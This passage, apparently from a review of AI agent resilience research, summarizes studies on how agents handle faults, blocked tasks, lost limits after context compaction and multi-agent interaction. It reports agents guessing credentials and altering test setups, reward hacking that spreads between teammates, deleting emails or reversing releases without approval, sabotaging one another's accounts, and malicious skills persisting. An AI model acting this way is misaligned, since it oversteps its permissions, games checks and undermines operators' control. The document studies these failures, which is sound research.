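If nothing has changed yet, a plain retry works as well as any other method. Once a change is half finished, the agent needs a way to both inspect and repair it. In a cloud deployment task, the check found that the new service was already running, so the agent skipped the second deployment and redirected traffic. In a version-control task, the interruption left behind a lock file that the method had no way to remove.

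The keys had little effect in this comparison because none of the four services recognized them. When the researchers changed the services in all 12 of their test tasks to recognize keys, the same two newer models recovered from lost confirmations 97.24% of the time and produced no duplicates. Leveson would probably expect this result, since the improved design stays safe even when the controller lacks information about what happened.

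### Preventing duplicates and knowing what happened

An idempotency key can stop a customer from being charged twice and still leave the company unsure whether the payment went through. Xu (2026) studied this problem in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, using a harness, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The November 2026 experiment reused 96 recorded model responses, so its results concern the harness, not the decisions of a live agent. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies and repeated requests, in 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux.

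The full version of the software kept a permanent record of each action and used keys that the target system recognized. After a fault, it also checked its record against the target system to find out what had actually happened. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never duplicated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117.

Xu then switched off reconciliation and kept the keys. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the software crashed just after an action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In that case, the customer would pay once, but the renewal would remain unresolved until somebody looked into it.

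With this protection, the full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one, although Xu did not measure how much each safeguard slowed it. The full version also marked an action as complete only if evidence had been saved. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A company that handles payments may accept the slowdown and unresolved actions, while one that uses agents to post routine status updates may prefer an occasional duplicate.

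### Advice that made agents stop

Giving an agent advice is much easier than changing a payment service. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested whether advice helps. The agents worked in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. They had to read files about an incident, check the existing issues, create a new one, write a report and verify the result.

Some runs had no fault. In others, GitLab appeared to rate-limit requests for one or five seconds, returned several server errors, or gave the agent a forged verification. In one condition, the agent lost a permission it needed, so it could not finish. If an agent tried to finish with steps missing, the harness either offered it another turn in a neutral message or listed the missing steps and advised it how to proceed.

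The main experiment, also from November 2026, had 1,944 planned runs, including some with an older form of advice. The success rate with advice was 8.33 percentage points lower than with the neutral message for GPT-4o mini, the same for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.06 points higher for GPT-4.1. The last two comparisons are inconclusive because some results are missing.

In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini failed with advice but succeeded with the neutral message. GitLab had refused requests for only one or five seconds in all of them. After receiving the advice, the agent still had its tools but used none of them and reported that it could not finish. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked. Gupta could not establish that this instruction was the cause, but it is an obvious candidate. Developers might add such an instruction to prevent endless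 retrying, but it could also make the agent give up on a fault that lasts one second.

In 318 of the 1,879 runs with known results, the agent created the correct issue and report but failed the full requirements, usually because it had skipped some of the required reading. In such a case, the company can't assume that the agent would have noticed anything unexpected in the files.

Newer models did far better in a later experiment. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every case with a known outcome in which recovery was possible, even without advice. The improvement over the results from *Hell or High Water* looks large, but the tasks were also easier in one respect, because the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report. The harness also contributed by preventing duplicate writes. GPT-4o mini did benefit from a revised form of advice that included what the harness had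 recorded about earlier actions. On new but related tasks, it reached the correct final state in at least 161 of 192 runs, up from 142.

### Turning resilience into numbers

These benchmarks mostly count outcomes. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* also measures how an agent reaches them. Like Safety-II, it treats successful runs as worth studying. Its metrics cover three of Woods's four meanings of resilience and leave out sustained adaptability, which would take much longer to observe.

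Recovery cost represents rebound. To calculate it, the researchers compare each step of the recovery with a record of how that stage of the task normally goes. In simplified form,

*C* = (1/*W*) × Σ (*t*/*t*₀) × *g*

Here *W* is the work that normally remains at that point, *t* is the time a recovery step takes, *t*₀ is the normal time and *g* measures the excess effort and risk. Suppose a robot drops a cup when 10 units of work remain. It needs four steps to recover, each taking twice the normal time, with *g* = 1.5. The formula gives 4 × 2 × 1.5 / 10 = 1.2. If 20 units remained, the result would be 0.6.

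The researchers assess robustness using β, a measure of instability. They disturb a run slightly, for instance by rewording the instruction, and divide the change in how much the run fluctuates by the size of the disturbance. The largest ratio is β. They assess graceful extensibility using stress capacity, the highest stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which performance remains acceptable.

| Agent system | Tasks completed | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability β (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
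|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |

None of the ten systems tested was best at everything. CoPAL tolerated the most stress but was less stable than most. When the researchers modified an agent to cope better with high stress, its completion score in those tests rose from 0.833 to 0.917, but its recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6. This is consistent with Woods's claim that ordinary and extended capacity compete for the same resources, although a single modification is weak evidence for a general law.

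Hollnagel might object to β because it treats all fluctuation as instability. That makes it closer to Safety-I than to the theory that inspired it. A bad score is fair when an agent changes its whole plan because somebody has reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. But the researchers also disturb physical conditions, and in those cases changing the plan may save the task.

### Faults the tester already knows

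Researchers have tried to make injected faults more realistic. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. This makes the test more like the problems developers have already had. However, it can't include problems that nobody has reported yet, and developers who know the benchmark can write a rule for every fault in it.

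Most tests are also simpler than a real outage. *UndoBench*, for instance, injects one fault per run, so it can't show what happens when the payment service and the system for checking payments fail together.

A planned fault may still surprise the agent, which doesn't know which fault is coming. But to score the response, the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as recovery, and usually makes sure that some route to it exists. Wang and colleagues guaranteed a second solution to every question, and Sachin Gupta's software checked for a particular issue and report. These experiments therefore measure robustness and rebound much better than how an agent responds to events nobody imagined.

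Suppose the sales database was permanently lost, and the reporting agent sent a provisional report and asked the finance department for a new source. A benchmark that checks for the usual finished report would count that as a failure.

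## Experiments: what agents do when a task is blocked

If the sales database is gone for good, the reporting agent can't produce its usual report by trying harder. Every further attempt wastes time and money, and some may do damage. A blocked task is therefore a better test of persistence than a difficult one, where an agent that looks stubborn at step 30 may find the answer at step 31. Researchers can also score a request for help on a blocked task as the right response.

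In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ImpasseBench from such tasks. They began with 102 jobs in which an agent repairs a bug in a Python program, then introduced one of twelve kinds of fault into the agent's working environment. Eight model configurations attempted the jobs with and without a tool for requesting help, for a total of 19,371 runs. Each run was limited to 80 steps. This was enough for normal work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished within the limit.

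| Blockers | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Six lasting barriers | The agent may not edit the source code | Check the options, then report what outside help is needed |
| Three limits on testing | The agent can edit the code but can't read the tests | Save the repair and say that it is unverified |
| Two temporary faults | The environment refuses two calls, then works again | Retry and carry on |
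| One mismatch | Somebody has already fixed the bug | Report that there is nothing to repair |

### When an agent has seen enough

Chen and colleagues wrote a card for each blocker, listing what an agent must have seen before it can reasonably conclude that it is stuck. If a software package is missing, for example, the agent must have seen both the original error and a failed attempt to install the package. If the environment stops responding, it must have seen three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two. The agents never saw the cards. A program compared each run's record with the relevant card and marked the first step at which the evidence was complete. A fixed deadline for stopping would be unfair, because agents run into the fault at different points.

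An agent that asks for help before that step has usually given up too early. An agent that keeps trying after it, even though only outside help can restore progress, is over-persisting. Neither agent repairs the bug, so a benchmark that counted only repairs would give both the same score.

The cards define good evidence, which is weaker than proof that the agent can do nothing more. In a follow-up experiment, Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired at least 46 of 100 programs while a package was missing, without asking for help. It could probably write a correct repair without running it. In those cases the steps after the marked point were not wasted. However, missing packages account for only about 6% of the runs with lasting barriers, and the cards seem much safer for files the agent cannot change.

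### What agents did next

On the six lasting barriers, without the help tool, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, typically within the first ten steps. But they then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 33.5% of runs continued until the budget ran out. The agents could always have submitted their work marked as unverified and explained why.

Chen and colleagues also searched the runs for unsafe requests, such as attempts to obtain credentials the agent had not been given or to make the tests check substitute code. Their search included requests that the environment refused, so the results show what agents tried rather than what damage they did. When the barrier was lasting, every unsafe request came after the evidence was complete.

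This timing is not very surprising, because an agent has little reason to look for a password until something shuts it out. The other tasks are more informative. In 3,260 runs where there was no blocker, the fault was temporary, or the bug was already gone, the researchers detected no unsafe requests. The same models sometimes broke the rules when they had no legitimate way to finish the task.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 13 that it could not edit the files it was supposed to repair, but it made 67 more calls. It tried to guess credentials at step 69, altered the test setup at step 74 so that the tests would run replacement code, and used up its budget at step 80. Its attempts became riskier as it ran out of ordinary ones. A single run can't establish a trend, but if this pattern is common, long persistence is worse than a calculation with a constant risk per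 attempt suggests.

### A tool for asking for help

The help tool ended the run and filed a ticket describing the blocker, the attempts so far and the help required. Agents were instructed to use it for lasting problems with the environment. In pairs of runs where the agent had enough evidence both with and without the tool, the tool reduced budget exhaustion from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after the agent had that evidence from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents took just as long to find the evidence with the tool as without it, so the difference came from how they acted on it.

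Agents received the tool and its instructions together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also can't show that agents became more careful about each request, because shorter runs leave fewer opportunities for unsafe requests, especially if those requests tend to come late.

The benefit varied widely between models. In this table, the figures before and after each arrow are for runs without and with the tool.

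| Model | Reached the run limit | Made an unsafe request | Filed a ticket when it could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 4.1% → 0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0% | 93.7% |
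| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 19.7% |

Chen and colleagues argue that over-persistence drives unsafe requests, but the results for Haiku and Sol complicate that claim. Without the tool, Haiku made an average of 66 calls after the evidence was available and Sol made 11, yet Sol was much more likely to make an unsafe request. Its rate of unsafe requests per call was more than forty times Haiku's. Persistence gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule, but models differ greatly in how often they take them. Choosing whichever of these two models stopped sooner would have meant choosing the one that made more unsafe requests.

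Kimi and Haiku also persisted in different ways. After the environment stopped responding for good, 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's. A harness that blocks identical retries would catch most of Kimi's wasted calls but almost none of Haiku's.

Agents with the tool also sometimes handed the task over too early. On the fault that clears after two refused calls, they did so in 10 of 816 runs, and none of the ten had produced a repair. Terra made nine of these handoffs, all among the 15 runs where its file editor failed first. It made none in the 87 runs where its command line failed first. In 14 other runs, Terra and Kimi carried on after the same editor failure and produced a repair every time, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. In most of these runs, they used the command line instead.

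The tool also did not help when the bug was already gone. Agents correctly reported this and left the code alone in about 11% of runs, with or without the tool.

### A reminder, and the quality of the tickets

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor, a set of rules in the harness that detects telling combinations of errors, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. When the monitor finds one, the harness reminds the agent to review what it can still do and offers a partly completed ticket, but the agent is free to continue.

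The monitor was tested on 102 new tasks with five lasting barriers. Whenever the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and let the agent resume. With the monitor, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs instead of 16.3%, and repaired the program in 21.8% instead of 7.6%. More than half of the additional repairs came from one barrier, source files that the agent was not allowed to edit.

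On tasks without a blocker, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without the monitor and 49.0% with it. These results were too uncertain to meet the researchers' preset standard for harmlessness. But the monitor sent no reminders in those runs, so it could hardly have caused the difference.

GPT-5.6 Terra, serving as a judge, rated 3,149 tickets from the main experiment and found that 74.1% contained enough information to act on. Nearly all the tickets explained the blocker and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. An engineer who receives such a ticket may redo finished work or trust an untested change. Terra rated its own tickets highest, finding 92.1% of them sufficient. It was not told which model had written each ticket, but nobody has checked its ratings against human judgments.

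### Refusals that point to a permitted route

When the obvious route is closed but another permitted one is open, the harness can tell the agent about the alternative. *The Detour Is the Danger*, a study of failed protections, tested this with four models and twelve tasks. In one kind of task, an agent has to scan a file for sensitive information before uploading it, and the scanner fails the first three times.

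The researchers compared three versions of the harness. The first allowed the agent to upload the file without a scan. The second blocked any action that lacked a required protection. The third also blocked these actions, but gave the agent instructions for obtaining equivalent protection in a permitted way. All three gave the agent the same tools, so the permitted route was always available.

Without refusals, Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks after such a fault, but kept the protection intact in only 7. With refusals, no agent lost a required protection in any of 576 planned runs, half of them without a fault. A working gate should achieve this, so the number of tasks the agents still completed is more informative. GPT-4o mini finished 26% of the faulted tasks when it got a refusal alone and 64% when it also got guidance. DeepSeek Flash's completion rate rose from 78% to 100% with guidance.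 DeepSeek V4 Pro almost always found the permitted route by itself. The gain for GPT-4o mini is uncertain because the confidence interval for the matched comparison reaches zero.

Repeated failures made some models more likely to drop a protection. In a related experiment without a gate, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped a protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protective service failed once, 16 when it failed twice and 20 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping a protection in 13, 10 and 11 runs.

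A harness that offers an agent another route also has to keep checking that the agent is still authorized to take it. In scripted tests without a language model, software that relied on an earlier authorization allowed all 112 operations whose authorization had since expired, changed or become impossible to check. A version that checked again before each operation blocked all 112.

### How a limit disappears from the agent's history

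A gate in the harness works even if the rule behind it is no longer in the agent's context, but many limits exist only in the agent's instructions. When the history of a task gets too long, the harness usually has a model summarize it and then discards the original. This is called compaction. A blocked agent may reach this point early because its failed attempts fill up the history. If the summary leaves out a limit, the agent continues without it.

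Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied the consequences in 1,800 runs with five models in simulated workplaces. In one task, an agent prepares to reverse a faulty software release. It has instructions not to carry out the reversal, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check fails. The check fails, and then a tool for reversing the release directly becomes available. A model called hy4-preview asked the owner for approval when the summary included the limit, but reversed the release when the summary omitted it.

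The first experiment varied whether agents could see their limits and whether the forbidden action was possible. These are the shares of runs in which an agent crossed a limit:

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits omitted | 0% | 55% |

In ten further settings, agents crossed a limit in 62% of runs when the limits were missing and in none when the researchers restored them. The missing limits caused the violations, not summarizing itself. In four of those settings, agents crossed a limit in 87% of runs when the summary left it out and in none when the summary kept it. The 87% is probably higher than usual, because these four settings were among those with the most violations.

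The experiment measures what agents do by default when software permits an action that nobody has approved. Crossing the limit should not be called disobedience, since the agent no longer has the instruction that set it. In the ten further settings, hy4-preview crossed a limit that was missing from its instructions in 30% of runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 92%, so some models were much more likely to ask first. Experienced employees often ask first without being told to, which is one of the things Hollnagel's theory assumes.

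Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their results do not show how often real summaries omit them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted limits into long conversations and found that automatic summaries preserved an average of 17% of the limits. They also told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions. After the summary and a message to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. Repeating the limit at that point reduced this to 13 sessions, so the lost instruction did not account for all the deletions. Software that stored limits separately from the summary preserved more than 90% of them.

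The losses were smaller in real coding sessions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 sessions and found that 81% survived the next summary. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and often put limits into conversations assembled from unrelated ones, which may explain much of the difference. But the summaries of real sessions still lost 36.8% of instructions about what the agent should leave alone, compared with 6.2% of those about what it should build. The agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but they may not show what it was told to avoid.

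Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In another test, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating on a programming task, and about two were missing after the tenth. But the agents that cheated started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why. Agents may also gradually become less likely to follow a limit as a conversation grows longer, even while the limit is still in the history. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this weakening from deletion by a summary.

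### Why agents keep going

Chen and colleagues argue that coding agents learn to keep trying because developers reward them for completing tasks. They see the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a sign of the same tendency. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it. All eight models in their study came from companies that want agents to finish their work, yet the GPT-5.6 models always stopped before the limit.

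A simpler explanation is that the agents had little reason to stop. Their instructions gave them 80 steps, and without the help tool they had no sign that anybody was available to help, so another attempt may have seemed to have no downside. Adding the tool and its instructions changed the agents' behavior greatly without retraining, which supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues could reply that training determines what a model does when its instructions don't mention stopping.

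The software loop around the model may also be at fault. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, argue that this loop does not treat a refusal as final or check whether the agent is making progress. In one of their runs, an agent calculated an average correctly, then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. In another, an agent refused to delete a patient's record but later tried to delete it. This pilot study used older models and only four tasks, none of them blocked, so it did not test how agents handle blocked tasks. The loop can't be the full explanation, because the models in ImpasseBench all used the same one, yet the share of runs that reached the run limit ranged from 0% to 90% across models.

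Pressure to finish seems to matter much less than missing limits. When Ying and colleagues added urgency to tasks with missing limits and a forbidden action within reach, violations rose from 49.3% to 60.7%. This is only weak evidence against the training explanation, because a habit from training could operate without urgency in the instructions. A direct test would train two copies of one model and reward only one of them for handing over blocked tasks in time.

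### Escalation as capacity and as bound

Woods would approve of a well-timed ticket because the agent extends its adaptive capacity by drawing on someone else's. The restoration experiment fits that view, because the agent repaired nothing at any of the five barriers until the script had removed the barrier. Leveson would also approve, but because the agent, as a controller, stopped before it reached a hazard. The fall in unsafe requests fits her view, although the refused requests had not necessarily created any hazard.

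Leveson and Hollnagel would still disagree about how far to rely on the help tool. Filing a ticket is the agent's choice, and 29 runs with the tool contained unsafe requests after the evidence had arrived. A gate does not depend on that choice, so Leveson has good reason to want one wherever a single violation would be unacceptable. Hollnagel can point to GPT-4o mini, which finished only about a quarter of its tasks when the gate refused without explanation. Guiding agents to a permitted route recovered many of the lost successes without loosening the constraint, which suggests that his objection applies more to refusals without guidance than to constraints in general.

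A ticket adds capacity only if somebody answers it. In the restoration experiment, a script answered every ticket immediately, so the gain in repairs applies to cases where help is immediate.

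## Experiments: adaptation that spreads between agents or persists across tasks

In a company, the helper may be another agent with its own task. The two may share a job queue, edit the same files and read each other's notes. One agent's workaround can then interfere with the other's work, or the other agent can copy it. An agent that keeps notes can also reuse a workaround in later tasks where it isn't suitable.

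### When each agent does well and the system fails

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of the company's own models. In one, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Because a rejected job might be accepted on the next try, each agent had a good reason to retry quickly. Soon the agents were running programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A test with a single agent would probably have rewarded the same habit, because no other agent would have been competing for the queue.

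Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started a programming project together, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. Duplicate names are a nuisance, but shared mistakes can be much worse. Suppose three agents check every refund, and each misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one fraud in a thousand gets past all three. If their mistakes are identical, one in ten does, the same as with a single agent.

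In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and told none of them about the others. The agents repeatedly overwrote one another's work. They were at cross-purposes, in Woods's sense, although each could regard its own changes as repairs. They then turned to sabotage, disabling one another's accounts, running scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and disguising their code as somebody else's. The agents reached a truce in 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a person to intervene.

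A group can also fail to use what one member knows. Anthropic had groups of four agents make choices, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents had favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If one of four agents at the online shop noticed that the logs were an hour old, the other three might still outvote it.

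### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how a forbidden workaround spreads. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The agent total counts each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for their particular inputs, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the bad test, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer for that input. Such cheating is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting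 a flaw in the grading. The task was also blocked but had a permitted way to report the blocker, much like those in ImpasseBench.

Agents in teams could open a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The harness labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. One of those tests was wrong, so correct programs failed and only cheating programs were labeled "accepted".

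When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. But a third of team agents cheated in the opening round, when the file was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

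Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. A later one varied the number of accepted cheats on display for three models:

| Model | No cheat shown | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models. As Vaid acknowledges, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

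An accepted cheat might spread because agents treat the acceptance label as permission, or because the code shows them how to pass. The evidence supports both explanations. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed visible to everyone, though, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats cheated as well.

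Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned others early enough. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. A single warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code from six neighbors, without labels. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. On the first problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Cheating neighbors were not assigned at random, so the experiments with labels are better evidence of cause. No agent cheated on the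 second problem, which accounted for a third of the submissions, so how far a cheat spreads evidently depends a great deal on the task.

Hollnagel's potential to learn includes learning from successes. These agents did that, but an automatic check had marked the wrong things as successes. Vaid's main remedy is to label code "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests. The system that manages the agents could make the same error, since Hu and colleagues found that reward hacking can steer new tasks toward the agents that cheat. A manager who assigns work by pass rate would have the same problem.

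### Sharing apple trees

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of disruptions that threaten its joint welfare. They measure it in a game where players pick apples. How fast apples grow back depends on how many are left on the tree, and a tree disappears permanently when a player takes its last apple. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does so, the apples soon run out.

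*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* tested groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents in this game, with and without the ability to talk. A greedy bot picked apples throughout, and each of the nine scenarios had one to three sudden losses. In each loss, each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed, except on trees that were down to their last apple.

The researchers tracked four indicators, namely the apples left, the trees left, how equally the players ate and how long they went between apples. In the original method, the score for one indicator after one disruption is

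*J* = (*t* + *F* × *d* + *G* × *r*) / (*t* + *d* + *r*)

Here *t* is the time before the disruption, *d* the time from the disruption to the worst point, and *r* the time from the worst point to the end. *F* and *G* are the group's average levels during the decline and the recovery, as fractions of a reference level. Suppose the disruption comes at step 50, the worst point at step 70 and the end at step 250. If the group averages 60% of the reference level during the decline and 80% during the recovery, it scores (50 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.8 × 180) / 250, or about 0.82.

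A harmonic mean then combines the indicators, so one very bad result drags the score down. Three indicators at 1 and one at 0.2 give 0.5, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary average. The formula penalizes late losses only lightly. A group that loses everything at step 200 of 250 still scores 0.8 on the affected indicator, because the first 200 steps count as perfect. This matters less when all the groups face the same shocks at the same times.

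How resilient a group looks also depends on the reference level. A group that plays badly even without disruptions has little performance to lose, so it could seem resilient when compared with its own usual performance. The comparison with people therefore used the same reference level for all four kinds of group.

People scored higher than the GPT-4 agents throughout, and their scores hardly fell as the shocks got worse. Talking helped people only a little and the agents much more, but the agents still did badly when the shocks were both frequent and severe. People and agents ate at similar rates and shared about equally. The researchers think people scored higher because they tended to leave the last apple on each tree, while the agents tended to take it. If so, people did better mainly because they had kept something in reserve before the shock, as Woods would recommend.

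The agents answered 20 questions about their experience after each scenario and carried the resulting memories into the next. Their scores fell, but every group played the scenarios from easiest to hardest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of increasing difficulty.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and these agents played a visual game through written descriptions, so the gap may not exist for current agents. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also tested small networks trained on the game itself. These networks coped better than the language-model agents when apples vanished, but the language-model agents coped better with greedy bots that were present temporarily, because they changed how they harvested after the bots left.

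### Lessons that outlast the task

The apple-picking agents kept their lessons as memories, which the harness adds to the context when they seem relevant. An agent can also store a skill, which is a procedure or piece of code it can reuse, or rewrite its standing instructions. Some systems update the model itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 683 papers, calls an agent self-evolving when its own experience changes any of these and so changes what it does later.

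Suppose the reporting agent writes a note after the night of the timeout that the accounting server has the same figures as the sales database. A month later, it turns the note into a script that logs in to the accounting server whenever a query fails, and the company's other agents copy the script. The note was true and the script works, but an observation from one night has become standard procedure for the whole company without anyone approving it at any stage.

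The survey's central point is that a lesson that did no harm where the agent learned it can become unsafe when the agent keeps it longer, applies it more widely or lets it trigger actions. An agent that succeeds with a method on one task has evidence that the method is useful, but not permission to use it elsewhere. Summarizing can also broaden a lesson by accident. If a user wants short answers on one project and the summary leaves out which project, the agent ends up with a general rule that the user never gave.

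Deleting the original lesson may not repair the damage. In the EVOMAL experiment described by Chen, Feng and colleagues, agents imitated planted malicious skills when writing their own. The experimenters then removed all eight planted skills. Five rounds into the experiment, agents running on Qwen3 were still storing new skills with the malicious pattern on 68% of tasks, and agents running on Gemma 4 did so on 29.4%. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal at once. An honest mistake could presumably spread in the same way, and the company would have to find every note, script and shared file derived from it. The survey found little research on repairing such copies, or on whether a lesson comes back after the agent resumes learning.

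### The tested agent and the agent in use

An agent tested with an empty memory may behave rather differently after months of use, even if its model never changes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. With all seven models, the agents became less safe on each of three benchmarks.

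Longer prompts can also change a model's behavior, so the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful requests on which agents using a web browser did what they should have refused to do:

| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
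| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the decline in safety. Zhao and colleagues think this is because records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but never when to stop. Retrieving more records at a time made agents less safe, and no model returned to its original level of safety as it continued. The change was larger in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), where a coding agent's rate of carrying out harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after it built up a memory.

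*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes memory misevolution, in which an agent saves work that earned good feedback and reuses it when a new task looks similar. Tool misevolution is the corresponding drift in the tools an agent builds or downloads.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents that stored refusals as well as completed tasks stayed safer but refused more harmless requests. How an agent retains experience also seems to matter. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore remove much of a bad influence, but the results on stored experience show that it doesn't reliably remove all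 of it.

### The case for continued adaptation

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *R2AI* that freezing an agent after testing also fails as a precaution, because attackers invent new methods and the agent's surroundings change while its defenses stay the same. They compare safety to an immune system, which protects the body by continuing to learn. They call their goal resistant and resilient AI, where resistance means withstanding known threats and resilience means recovering from unforeseen ones and adapting to them.

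The design uses a fast model to screen inputs and outputs and a slower one to reason about difficult cases. Both train in a "safety wind tunnel", where one program keeps generating attacks and another checks the responses. The tunnel also checks that old weaknesses stay fixed. New attacks draw on problems from real use.

They argue for long-term safety by the same induction used for a harness that permits only safe moves, but here each step is an update to the system. If the first version is within a defined safety margin and every update preserves safety, every later version is safe. The assumption about updates is much harder to satisfy, because a harness can check an action against a rule, while whoever approves an update has to know how the changed agent will behave in situations it has not met yet.

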